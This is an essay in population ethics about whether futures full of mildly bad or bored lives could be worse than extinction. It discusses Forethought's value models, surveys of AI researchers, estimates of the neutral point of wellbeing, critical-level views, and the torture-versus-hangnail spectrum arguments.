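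Forethought argues that mostly great futures are a narrow target, partly because a single flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. It compares such a future to a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to that of a typical life than to the best ones. In a simple model, the value of the future is the product of N independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected product is 2^−N, which halves with each added factor. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th scores 0.48, about fourteen times as much as the one at the 75th.

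In the model, one severe flaw greatly reduces a future's value. Four factors at 0.9 and one at 0.05 average 0.73, but their product is 0.03. A mild flaw has a much smaller effect. If all five factors are at 0.9 and boredom reduces one of them to 0.8, the product falls from 0.59 to 0.52, and the future is still mostly great. The model also can't produce a future that is bad on balance, since a product of positive numbers is positive. So it may help to explain large shortfalls, but it doesn't cover persistent mild disvalue.

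Small amounts of disvalue matter far more on moral views that cap value and add up goods and bads separately. Forethought finds that on such a view, a future cannot be mostly great if even one part in 10^22 of its resources is used for bads rather than goods.

Suppose we measure goods and bads in units of one star system, so that a common-sense utopia around one star contains 1 unit of goods. Let the value of x units be x/(1 + x), which is 0.5 for one unit and never quite reaches 1. (This function is invented for illustration; Forethought's argument covers any function with the right shape.) On a view that totals separately, we apply the function to the goods and to the bads, then subtract the second result from the first. On a view that totals jointly, we subtract the bads from the goods, then apply the function to the difference.

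| Future | Goods | Bads | Value, separate totals | Value, joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia around one star | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utopia around 10^22 stars, except for one | about 10^22 | 1 | just under 0.5 | almost 1 |
| Utopia around 10^22 stars, with everyone slightly bored | 10^22 | 5 × 10^20 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

The second row shows Forethought's result. Goods are so plentiful that their value has almost reached its ceiling, so adding more is nearly worthless. The first unit of bads still counts in full and removes half of the total value.

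This assumes that the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes, rather than to the universe as a whole, and that it is low enough for a single common-sense utopia to reach half of it. It also assumes that civilization has spread to all of the roughly 10^22 stars it can reach, and that a unit of bads is as bad as a unit of goods is good. If bads weigh more than goods, or have no floor, an even smaller share is enough. Forethought thinks that separate totals without a floor are perhaps the least implausible kind of view with a ceiling, because joint totals also have a strange implication. If galaxies of goods exactly cancel a million galaxies of bads, adding one happy solar system makes the whole future mostly great.

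The third row extends the argument to slight boredom, on the assumption that it is a twentieth as bad as a wonderful life is good. If everyone is slightly bored, the total badness nearly reaches the limit that the view allows, and the future comes out about as good as extinction. This is hard to believe, and it depends on counting the boredom in a good life as a separate bad. If we first work out how well each life goes overall, a good life with some boredom in it counts as a good, and the problem disappears. Mildly bad lives would still count as bads, so twenty or so star systems full of them might rule out a mostly great future. All of this assumes that slight harms can be summed.

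### Comparing a likely mild future with an unlikely terrible one

We can compare mild and extreme futures using a scale like Forethought's and some invented probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a mildly negative future worth −0.01, and a 0.1% chance of a terrible one worth −1, as far below extinction as the best feasible future is above it.

- Mildly negative future: 0.3 × −0.01 = −0.003
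- Terrible future: 0.001 × −1 = −0.001

The mild future contributes −0.003 in expected value, three times as much disvalue as a terrible future with a value of −1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance. But if the terrible future's value is −10, it contributes −0.01, more than the mild one. The terrible future ranks as the larger concern if its value is below −3, and nobody knows that value to within a factor of ten. In an illustration of how moral views differ, Forethought puts the worst feasible future at −1 on two views and at −10,000 on another. At −10,000, a chance of one in three million would be enough to match the mild future.

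The figure of −0.01 also gives mildly bad lives more weight than it appears to, because it assumes the largest possible population. If the best feasible lives score 10, it represents lives that average −0.1. On a view without a ceiling, the same lives around a single star would be worth about −10^−24, which is negligible. So the case for worrying about mildly bad lives on the total view depends on their existing on a cosmic scale.

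People who work on shortfalls usually compare futures by how far each falls below the best one, rather than by expected disvalue. By that measure, extinction loses 1 and the mildly negative future loses 1.01, a difference of 1%. Dickens uses this kind of comparison to argue that disappointing futures are about as important as existential catastrophes, since both fall far short of what is possible.

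The comparison is correct, but it doesn't show whether a future is good or bad. On a view with no ceiling on value, even a common-sense utopia in our solar system is worth almost 1 less than the best future. Forethought gives this utopia an illustrative value of 0.0001 on such a view and 0.8 on views with a ceiling. Someone who looks only at the loss will see little difference between a splendid civilization around one star, a mildly miserable one across the universe, and no civilization at all.

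The value of preventing a future also depends on which future replaces it. Dickens imagines equal chances of extinction, staying on Earth, and settling the galaxy, which he takes to be a trillion times better than staying on Earth. He concludes that eliminating the chance of staying on Earth would be a trillion times better than eliminating the chance of extinction. This follows because he assumes that the probability removed from one outcome always goes to the next better outcome, so preventing extinction only leads to a future on Earth. If preventing extinction led to settling the galaxy instead, the two actions would be almost equally valuable.

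The same point applies to a comparison in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future will have 10% of its feasible value if it does, making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. If the surviving future instead had −1% of its feasible value, making survival certain would subtract 0.2%, so preventing extinction would be slightly harmful. The sign of the future's value therefore matters even when the size of the loss barely changes.

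### How likely people think the middle is

Few people have estimated the probability of middling futures. Dickens, whose essay draws on work up to 2020, collected the public estimates he could find, then polled a Facebook group for effective altruists and got twelve responses. The median probability that "humanity achieves its long-term potential" was 8%, and the mean was 19%. For a future in which civilization lasts and avoids dystopia but "never achieves its potential", the median was 40% and the mean 39%. For a long-term future "better than the world today, but less than 1000 times better", the median was 40% and the mean 41%. Answers to each question ranged from 0.1% or less to 90% or more.

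These answers are mostly about shortfalls. Dickens's own estimates are closer to the subject. He gave a one in three chance that civilization would last a long time but be "net negative or only weakly net positive", though that category still combines mildly bad futures with slightly good and very bad ones. He also collected estimates of the probability that human-inspired colonization of space "will cause net suffering if it happens". Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, gave it 72%, and the forecaster Pablo Stafforini gave it 1%. Dickens had once said 40%, though he no longer entirely agrees with his answers from that time.

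AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had many more participants. All 2,778 had published at leading AI venues, and they made up 15% of those contacted. They were told to assume that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then asked how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". In October 2023, 2,704 of them divided 100% among five answers. The example of an extremely good impact was "rapid growth in human flourishing", and the example of an extremely bad one was "human extinction".

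| Answer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely good" | 23% | 10% |
| "On balance good" | 29% | 25% |
| "More or less neutral" | 21% | 20% |
| "On balance bad" | 18% | 15% |
| "Extremely bad" | 9% | 5% |

On average, the researchers thought "on balance bad" twice as likely as "extremely bad". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar result from a 2019 survey, with means of 16% and 7% for the same two answers. But "on balance bad" is a very wide category. It could include permanent tyranny or great inequality as well as boredom, and an impact can be bad for humanity while people's lives remain good. The 18% is better read as a rough ceiling on the probability these researchers would give to mildly bad futures than as an estimate of that probability.

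The journal article on the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), also reports how much concern 1,345 participants thought eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Misinformation ranked highest. The scenario closest to persistent mild disvalue, in which automation makes people "struggle to find meaning in their lives", was the one that the fewest participants thought deserved extreme concern. Grace and colleagues point out that the answers don't show whether people rated a scenario low because they thought it unlikely or because they thought it not very bad.

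These appear to be the latest published figures from a large survey of AI researchers that separates the two kinds of bad outcome. AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 mentions a 2024 round with results "coming soon". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but that is a view about policy rather than a probability. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared 241 language models with the researchers of 2023, using the survey's question about extinction and disempowerment, which has no middle option.

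Future populations may consist largely of digital minds, so forecasts that cover only humans could miss most of the lives that matter. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts about the net welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one is created, assuming that the first is a machine-learning system created by 2040. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer was 5.0 and the mean 4.4. A fifth of the experts expected a negative total, which isn't the same as the group giving that outcome a 20% probability. A total can be slightly negative because every mind is slightly unhappy or because a few are in agony while most are content.

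## Where a life stops being good: the zero point

Suppose that 10^15 people live in a slightly bored future, and that each life is worth 0.1 on a scale where the best feasible life gets 10. On the total view, this future is far better than extinction. Now suppose that we have put the zero point slightly too low, and that each life is really worth −0.1:

- 0.1 × 10^15 = 10^14
- −0.1 × 10^15 = −10^14

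Suppose every life in a future is rated at 0.1, but the zero point was set 0.2 too low. Correcting the error makes each life worth −0.1, so the future is now as much worse than extinction as it was better before, although nothing in anyone's life has changed. If each life were rated at 5.5, the same correction would lower the total by less than 4%. The error matters for lives close to zero, and a future of slight boredom might consist of such lives.

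People who compare charities already face this problem. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) describes the usual way of valuing extra years of life, which is to subtract the neutral point from the person's wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10 and multiply the result by the number of years. Someone who gains 30 years at 7 out of 10 gains (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 units if the neutral point is 5, and (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 if it is 2. For someone at 4 out of 10, the same 30 years are a loss of 30 units if the neutral point is 5, and a gain of 60 if it is 2.

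### Three ways of fixing zero

The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* defines the neutral point as the level of wellbeing at which existing and not existing are equally valuable for someone. One way to find it is to look for a life that a person would be indifferent to having. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested a good version of this test, in which a life is above the neutral point only if you would choose to live it in addition to your own. This avoids the fear of death, which may distort answers when surveys ask people whether they would rather be dead.

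We can also start from single experiences and ask whether a person would be indifferent to skipping an hour if everything it achieves got done anyway. A hedonist might prefer to measure the feelings directly, subtracting the unpleasant ones from the pleasant ones. Zero is then the point where they cancel out.

These tests can disagree about the same life. Imagine a woman who translates poetry in a future where AI translates everything instantly and better. Of her sixteen waking hours each day, she spends six on her translations, which she finds slightly tedious, and four with nothing to do, which is about equally unpleasant. Two hours are neutral, and she spends four happily with friends. If a tedious or idle hour scores −1 and an hour with friends +2, her daily balance is −10 + 8 = −2, so her life is slightly bad on the hedonist's test.

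If she could skip hours, though, she would skip only the four idle ones. She wants to work on the poems herself, tedium included, so by her own choices twelve of her sixteen hours are worth having. But she might be indifferent between this whole life and never existing, because she can't see the point of a lifetime of unneeded translations.

She isn't confused, because the three results measure different things. The balance of feeling measures only how her hours feel. Her choices about skipping also reflect what she wants to be doing, and her view of the whole life reflects what she thinks it amounts to. A hedonist has reason to trust the balance of feeling, and a desire theorist will prefer one of the others. Dupret and Plant similarly suspect that no single neutral point fits all measures of wellbeing, and that one has to decide what wellbeing is before looking for its neutral point.

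The balance of feeling also depends on how much an unpleasant hour counts against a pleasant one. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants (Caviola 2022, *Population ethical intuitions*), people thought a population needed more happy than unhappy members to be good on the whole. If unpleasant feelings count double, the translator's balance falls from −2 to −12.

### Asking people where zero is

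Dupret and Plant collected eight survey estimates of the neutral point, several of them unpublished. All use a 0 to 10 scale, but the scales don't all measure the same thing.

| What the survey asked about | Participants | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 |
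| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| The level at which one would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| The minimum acceptable level for living another year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

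The average is 2.82, or 2.58 if larger samples count for more, but it combines answers to different questions and so isn't an answer to any of them. The figures of 1.26 and 5.30 come from the same Happier Lives Institute pilot survey of life satisfaction, so changing the question moved the neutral point by four units, twenty times the error that reversed the sign of the bored future.

The estimate of 2.00 has been the most influential, since the British government's guidance on wellbeing cites it. MacAskill lists reasons for caution in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, his 2022 book on the importance of the long-run future. Interviews showed that some participants had misunderstood the question. About half gave answers implying that no life on the scale was below neutral, while a significant minority implied that a life at the bottom was infinitely bad. If we take the estimate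 at face value, about 5% of the world's people are below neutral, because they rate their lives at 0 or 1, and another 5% are exactly at neutral.

If we instead chose the zero point on principle, the natural candidate would be the midpoint, 5, because someone there is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. But many people rate their lives below 5, and Dupret and Plant point out that living longer would then count as bad for those people. Putting zero at the bottom of the scale implies that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony. A point in between avoids both results but looks arbitrary. Dupret and Plant suggest that people who put zero near 2 may expect someone with a life satisfaction of 2 to feel neither happy nor unhappy on balance. If so, the neutral point could be 5 on a scale of happiness and about 2 on a scale of life satisfaction.

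Other surveys ask people directly whether their own lives contain more happiness or suffering. According to Astral Codex Ten, MacAskill's book reports that 16% of Americans say more suffering, 40% say more happiness, and 44% say the two are equal. Only 9% wish they had never been born. If the same people answered both questions, at least 7% think their lives contain more suffering than happiness but don't regret having been born. This is the same kind of disagreement as in the translator's case.

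Counting feelings gives a more positive result. In one study that MacAskill describes, 74% of respondents had felt more positive than negative feelings the day before, and 18% more negative than positive. The researchers asked whether people had smiled or laughed, and whether they had felt enjoyment, worry, sadness, depression or anger. MacAskill objects that these answers ignore intensity, since it takes much less to smile once than to feel depressed. The study is also less useful for judging a future of slight boredom, because none of its questions is about boredom. Someone who was bored all day and laughed once would count as having had a positive day.

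### The hours people would skip

The psychologists Killingsworth, Stewart and Greene tried to find the zero point for single experiences. critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022) summarizes their unpublished study as described in MacAskill's book. The researchers contacted about 8,500 people at random times of day and asked what they were doing, how long it would last, and whether they would skip to the end of it if doing so had no negative consequences. Someone making tea, for example, could skip to drinking it. On average, people chose to skip about 40% of their waking time, or almost six and a half hours a day.

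According to the blog, if we choose to skip something, it is worse than nothing. But people may also skip things out of impatience. In MacAskill's example, someone might want to skip an enjoyable drive to a theme park because the park will be even better. He says that would be a mistake, because they will get to the park either way and would only lose a pleasant drive.

MacAskill doubts that impatience explains the results. A smaller study asked people to look back on their day, when there was nothing left to be impatient for, and they wanted to skip a similar share of it. Happier people also wanted to skip less, but happiness should make no difference if people simply skip the hours they rank lowest.

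This is good evidence that skipping is related to how good an hour is, but it doesn't show that people skip only the hours worth less than zero. Suppose that everyone skips any hour worth less than +1, because a faintly pleasant hour doesn't seem worth sitting through. Happy people would still skip less, as they have fewer such hours, and people would make the same choices looking back. Yet many of the skipped hours would be slightly good. People may also keep an unpleasant hour because, like the translator, they want to do the task themselves, or because they dislike the idea of a shorter life. So the true share of bad hours could be lower or higher than 40%.

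This test is especially hard to apply to boredom, because wanting time to pass is part of being bored. Bored people will probably want to skip an hour whether it is clearly unpleasant or almost neutral.

A life can be good overall even if every hour the person would skip is bad. If 40% of a person's hours are worth −1 and the rest +2, the average hour is worth 0.8. To judge whole lives, the researchers had to compare the time people would skip with the time they would keep. About 12% of people were classed as wanting to skip their entire lives, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose writer admits to not fully understanding the method.

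### Are ordinary lives close to neutral?

If 12% is roughly right, most lives today are above zero, but that figure doesn't show how far above. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg, who had earlier written *Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?* (1996), argues in *The repugnant conclusion and worthwhile living* (2004) that even privileged lives are not far above zero. An ordinary day in a comfortable life, he says, contains long neutral periods, along with some pleasant and some unpleasant experiences that largely offset each other, leaving a small surplus. He thinks we overestimate that surplus because we remember selectively, evolution has disposed us to cling to life, and we adapt our preferences to what we have. He concludes that a life barely worth living may be much like our own, and that a vast population of such lives is therefore less repugnant than it sounds.

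The obvious objections are that we regard an early death as a terrible loss, few people kill themselves, and most of us would rather be conscious than unconscious. This seems to show that life is well above neutral. Ryberg answers that these attitudes often come from biological drives and our habit of pursuing goals, rather than from an assessment of how happy we are on balance.

This answer will satisfy hedonists more than others. If people want to go on living because they have goals, a desire theorist will say that achieving those goals is part of what makes their lives good. An objective-list theorist can add friendship and knowledge, which may be present during hours that feel neutral. Neutral hours also don't bring a life closer to zero. Four hours a day at +5 add up to 20 whether the remaining hours are neutral or spent asleep. Ryberg's argument requires pleasant and unpleasant hours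 to nearly cancel out, which is an empirical claim, and the evidence on skipping is too crude to settle it.

If he is right, slight boredom becomes much more serious. A life worth 6 is still very good if boredom lowers its value by half a unit. But if an ordinary comfortable life is worth only 0.3, the same boredom lowers it to −0.2.

### Critical levels and critical ranges

On the total view, a life that is good for the person living it also makes the world better. Critical-level views deny this for lives that are only slightly good. They set a critical level, c, which a new life must exceed for its existence to improve the world. The value of a population is the sum of each person's wellbeing minus the critical level:

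V = Σ (wellbeing − c)

In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley compares one person at welfare level 5 with three people at level 2. If the critical level is 0, as in the total view, the single person is worth 5 and the three together are worth 6. If the critical level is 4, the single person is worth 1 and the three together are worth −6.

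People adopt a positive critical level mainly to avoid Parfit's conclusion that enough drab lives are better than ten billion excellent ones. It has the same effect on the value of a bored future as raising the zero point. If the critical level c is 0.2, 10^15 lives worth 0.1 each have a total value of −10^14, even though every one of them is good for the person living it. Plant (2023), reviewing *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, notes that MacAskill settles on a low but positive critical level. Some philosophers want a higher one. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit describes John Broome's critical level as one at which lives are reasonably good. Many lives with a chronic mild bad could fall below that level.

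The standard objection is that such views can recommend adding tormented lives instead of good ones. Suppose that c is 4, and that we must add either ten people in torment, at −100 each, or a thousand people with modestly good lives, at 2 each:

- Ten tormented lives: 10 × (−100 − 4) = −1,040
- A thousand modestly good lives: 1,000 × (2 − 4) = −2,000

On this view, the outcome with the tormented lives is better. Philosophers call this implication the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit thought the name was unfair, because people who hold the view would also regret the tormented lives, but he could not see how the view could be true.

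Critical-range views use a range of critical levels instead of one. One population is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as great at every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 4, the person at 5 and the three people at 2 are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. A bored future of 10^15 lives at 0.1 is incommensurable with extinction, since its value is positive at c = 0 and negative at c = 4. Adding a thousand modestly good lives is no longer worse than adding ten tormented ones, but it isn't better.

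This incommensurability can also keep a real loss from making a population worse. Thornley starts with one person at 20, lowers that person to 19 and adds someone at 2. The value rises from 20 to 21 at c = 0 but falls from 16 to 13 at c = 4, so the new population is not worse, even though the change seems to combine a loss with an addition that is at best neutral. With enough additional people at 2, the first person could be in agony and the result would still not be worse. Broome, who defends a critical range, called such neutrality "greedy".

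### Imprecise exchange rates

Another problem for views with a single critical level, including the total view, is that they need an exact line between lives that improve the world and lives that make it worse. In his doctoral thesis, *Papers in Population Ethics* (2023), Thornley points out that two hangnails' worth of extra pain could then move a long, turbulent life across that line. Any number of such lives without the hangnails would be better than any number with them.

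Thornley suspects there is often no precise fact about how much good makes up for a given bad. He imagines a child who may have jelly only after eating five Brussels sprouts. Eating them may be neither worth it nor not worth it, and that might not change if the child had to eat only four. If the two options were exactly equal, removing one sprout would make the jelly worth it.

On his Imprecise Exchange Rates View, we record the goods and bads in a life separately and compare them using a range of weights. In the simplest version, the only good is happiness, h, and the only bad is suffering, s. If happiness has weight r, suffering has weight 1 − r, and the value of a life is:

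r × h − (1 − r) × s

For illustration, Thornley lets r vary from 0.4 to 0.6. A life is good if it is better than a blank life, which has no happiness or suffering, at every value of r in that range. It is bad if it is worse at every value, and otherwise it is neither. The table applies these weights to three lives from the earlier table of four futures, and to a life with slightly less boredom than the mildly bad one. Boredom counts as suffering.

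| Life | Happiness | Suffering | Value at r = 0.4 | Value at r = 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with a chronic mild bad | 6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.4 | Good |
| Drab but painless | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | Good |
| Bored, with some pleasures | 1 | 1.4 | −0.44 | 0.04 | Neither |
| Mildly bad | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Bad, but only just |

The drab life is good at every weight because it contains nothing bad to weigh against its small pleasures. The view therefore still implies that enough purely drab lives are better than any number of excellent ones. But it avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because the lives that make the world better are exactly those that are good for the people living them. It also makes neutrality less greedy. Adding blank lives leaves a population exactly as good as it was, and adding painless drab lives always improves it, so only lives that contain something bad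 can neutralize the good in other people's lives.

Thornley accepts the odd result that a good life needn't be better than one that is neither good nor bad. For example, a life with 1 unit of happiness and no suffering is good, and a life with 8 units of happiness and 7 of suffering is neither good nor bad, but the two are incommensurable. The second life is worth more than the first if happiness has over half the weight, and less if it has under half.

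A larger population doesn't make the sign any clearer. For 10^15 people living the third life in the table, the total runs from −4.4 × 10^14 to +4 × 10^13, depending on the weight, so their future is neither better nor worse than extinction. Better surveys could show how bored such people would be and how much they would enjoy the rest of their lives, but if Thornley is right, we might still be unable to tell whether their future would be good or bad.

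## Whether many mild harms can outweigh a few extreme ones

On the total view, enough mildly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of torment. If a life of torment scores −100 and a mildly bad life −0.5, on the scale where the best feasible life scores 10, then ten billion lives of torment add up to −10^12, and more than two trillion mildly bad lives are worse. A future of 10^15 mildly bad lives is 500 times as bad as the ten billion lives of torment.

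Other scores would change the number but not the answer. If a life of torment is worth −h and a mildly bad life −e, then m mildly bad lives are worse than n lives of torment whenever

m > n × h / e

A large enough m always satisfies this if h is finite and e is greater than zero. If torment is a million times worse than −100, it takes a million times as many bored people to outweigh it.

This is the mirror image of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, also called the negative, reverse or mirrored repugnant conclusion. *Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel 2022) traces it to *Critical levels and the (reverse) repugnant conclusion* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 1998) and *Mere Addition and Two Trilemmas of Population Ethics* (Carlson 1998). *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion* (Mulgan 2002) uses it against people who, like Ryberg, defend the total view by arguing that lives barely worth living are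 better than they sound. That defence raises the zero point, so lives just below zero are also better than they sound, yet the total view still implies that enough of them would be worse than billions of lives of agony.

Nebel gives an example that comes close to persistent mild disvalue. If most affluent Westerners have lives that are barely worth living, a life just short of worth living may be only slightly worse than theirs. Suppose, as before, that an ordinary comfortable life is worth 0.3 and that permanent boredom lowers it to −0.2. Five trillion people living like today's middle classes, but more bored, would then be as bad as ten billion people in torment. (A positive critical level has a similar effect, since it counts some good lives as bad for the world.)

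Thornley mentions one way to soften the conclusion. If a wide range of lives are neither good nor bad, a life just below that range is much worse than a life just above it. It then sounds less absurd that enough lives just below the range could outweigh agony. But many slightly bored lives would fall inside the neutral range, and a future full of them would contain no bad lives to add up.

### From torture to a hangnail

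Most people who hear the reverse repugnant conclusion want to reject it. The main argument for accepting it moves from extreme suffering to mild discomfort in small steps, each of which seems to make things worse. Larry Temkin developed the best-known version from an example by Stuart Rachels. *Comparing Harms* (Norcross 1997) presents it as a series of very long lives. Life A contains two years of excruciating torture, and life B contains four years of torture that is almost as intense. Each later life has slightly milder pain for twice as long, until life Y contains nothing worse than a mildly annoying hangnail that lasts more than 32 million years.

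Temkin also gives a shorter version with numbers. The pain starts at an intensity of 100, which represents torture, and each step reduces the intensity by 20% and doubles the duration. The last column is intensity times duration.

| Step | Intensity | Duration | Intensity × days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 2 days | 200 |
| 1 | 80 | 4 days | 320 |
| 5 | 33 | 64 days | about 2,100 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.6 years | about 22,000 |

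A moderately uncomfortable limp has an intensity of 11. Multiplying intensity by duration makes 5.6 years of limping about 110 times as bad as two days of torture. Temkin thinks the torture is worse. Norcross replies that the scale must be wrong, because it makes torture only about nine times as intense as a limp, whereas his torn ankle ligaments hurt far more than nine times as much as the limp that followed.

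The same argument works with numbers of people instead of years. Norcross starts with one death, which seems less bad than some large number of severe mutilations. Those seem less bad than a larger number of slightly milder injuries, and so on through broken ankles and mild sprains to a vast number of mild headaches.

Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, identifies the premises of the version about pain:

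- A finite series of slight reductions in intensity leads from torture to a hangnail.
- However long a pain lasts, a slightly milder pain would be worse if it lasted long enough.
- "Worse than" is transitive, so if C is worse than B and B is worse than A, then C is worse than A.

It follows that some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture. Norcross accepts this kind of result. Temkin and Rachels keep the first two premises and question transitivity. People with lexical views deny that every step makes things worse. Limited aggregation is the view that harms can be weighed against each other only when they are close enough in seriousness. It is mainly about whom we should help, and it allows a harm to be weighed against one harm but not another.

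### Giving up transitivity

Temkin argues that the transitivity of "worse than" conflicts with other claims that are about as hard to give up. He doesn't flatly deny transitivity, and he is reluctant to abandon any of the conflicting claims.

Norcross illustrates what can happen if "better than" is not transitive. A driver can send a runaway trolley down one of three tracks. On the left it will kill one person, in the middle it will break a million people's legs, and on the right it will give ten billion people a mild headache. If the driver does nothing, the trolley's three cars will separate and all three harms will happen. Suppose that one death is better than a million broken legs, that the broken legs are better than ten billion headaches, and that the headaches are better than one death. Whichever track the driver picks, another is better. Someone who ranked AI futures this way would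 likewise have no best future to aim for.

The judgments that create the cycle may also be unreliable. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* attributes them partly to a mental shortcut called similarity-based decision-making. When two pains are almost equally intense, people tend to ignore the difference and compare only how long they last, but they judge mainly by intensity when one pain is torture and the other is a hangnail.

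Pummer raises the more serious problem that giving up transitivity may not avoid the conclusion. His argument compares every pain with the same two years of torture. A longer period of torture is worse than those two years, and so is a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer still. If that pain is worse than the two years, so is an even milder one that lasts long enough. Repeating this step eventually shows that some period with a hangnail is worse than the two years, without relying on transitivity. To reject this argument, one would have to say that extra duration can make up for a slight drop in intensity when we compare two neighbouring pains, but not when we compare each of them with the torture. It is hard to see why that would be true.

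### Headaches, dust specks and a football match

If the premises are this difficult to reject, our reaction to the conclusion may be mistaken. Norcross suggests that we can't imagine 32 million years. Two years is the same fraction of that time as 2.6 minutes is of an eighty-year life. He thinks ten seconds of torture every five years would clearly be better than a hangnail that never stopped.

Norcross also describes a life with no extreme suffering. Someone spends 32 million years, or even just fifty, with tasteless food, unfulfilling relationships, uncomfortable clothes, a tedious job, a dirty one-room apartment, no curiosity and a permanent hangnail. Norcross thinks this life would probably not be worth living. Temkin stipulates that life A, which includes two years of torture, is worth living overall, so the drab life would be worse than life A.

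This is the closest that the debate comes to persistent mild disvalue, and it shows that a life can be bad without anything terrible in it. It is weaker evidence that tedium can outweigh torture, because life A also contains millions of good years and the comparison depends heavily on them. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for two years of torture will deny that life A is worth living, whatever Temkin stipulates.

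A more formal argument by Norcross has the same weakness. Lisa has two years of torture and 998 years of bliss. Bart lives for 100 years with a hangnail but is otherwise as happy as Lisa is in her blissful years. Norcross supposes that these lives are equally good. Lisa then gets another 10,000 blissful years and Bart another 10,900 years with the hangnail, and Norcross supposes that these additions are equally good too. Both lives now last 11,000 years. If equal additions to equal lives leave them equal, 11,000 years with a hangnail is as bad as two years of torture. But someone who thinks torture is especially bad would reject the first assumption, that the original lives are equally good.

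In his main example, Norcross thinks it could be right to kill an innocent person to spare a vast number of people an hour of mild headache, at least for people who judge acts only by their results. He points out that most of us accept something similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives, but few people think the country is obliged to impose one, even though the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. Norcross considers the objection that nobody can identify the victims of higher speed limits in advance, and replies that killing people is no better when we don't know who they are.

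But the people who gain from faster roads are largely the people who run the risk, and each of them may reasonably accept a slightly higher chance of dying for a quicker journey. Nobody in torment has accepted a similar trade to relieve other people's boredom.

In his 2007 essay *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, compares one person being tortured for fifty years with 3^^^3 people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. The number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion threes. Yudkowsky prefers the torture. The tiny harm and enormous number make the case a clean test of whether enough mild harms can always outweigh an extreme one, but a poor guide to boredom, because a speck that someone blinks away may not be bad enough to fall below zero. Nobody can picture 3^^^3 people, so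 our intuitions about the case also deserve even less trust than our intuitions about 32 million years.

T. M. Scanlon's case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) supports the opposite conclusion. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon holds that we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Almost everyone agrees, but the viewers mostly lose a pleasure, which is a shortfall in the terms used earlier, and suffer only a little annoyance. Norcross's headaches are a better match for mild disvalue because a headache is something bad that people feel, and the intuition against summing is less firm in that case.

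### The case for a threshold

Many people seem to feel that extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild discomfort, as Vinding notes in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (2022). Lexical views turn this intuition into a theory. DiGiovanni describes a version in which an act that doesn't increase certain forms of suffering overall is always preferable to one that does.

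Three considerations support the intuition that widespread mild boredom can't outweigh a few lives of torment. First, in a future of slight boredom, nobody is worse off than slightly bored. No one experiences the total boredom, however large it is, whereas someone does experience the whole of a life of torment. Second, extreme suffering may differ from boredom in kind, because a person can put up with boredom while getting on with other things, but a person in agony can't bear it and would give up anything to make it stop. Third, the total view assumes that a single number can represent how well a life goes, which isn't obvious.

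Nebel takes up the last point. Ordinary numbers have what mathematicians call the Archimedean property, which means that if you add a small positive number to itself often enough, you eventually exceed any larger one. Drops of milk work like this. Wellbeing may not, and Nebel represents each life by two numbers, an important component and a trivial one. We add each component separately across the population, then compare the important totals. The trivial totals only break ties. If torment is bad in the important way and boredom only in the trivial way, the earlier example becomes:

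- Ten billion lives of torment at (−100, 0): total (−10^12, 0)
- 10^15 bored lives at (0, −0.5): total (0, −5 × 10^14)

The tormented population is worse because its important total is lower, and no amount of added boredom would change that. On this view, more wellbeing is always better, as on the total view, but the view avoids both repugnant conclusions. Nebel finds the simple version too extreme, because even the smallest important loss would outweigh any trivial loss, so he develops a more moderate kind of priority.

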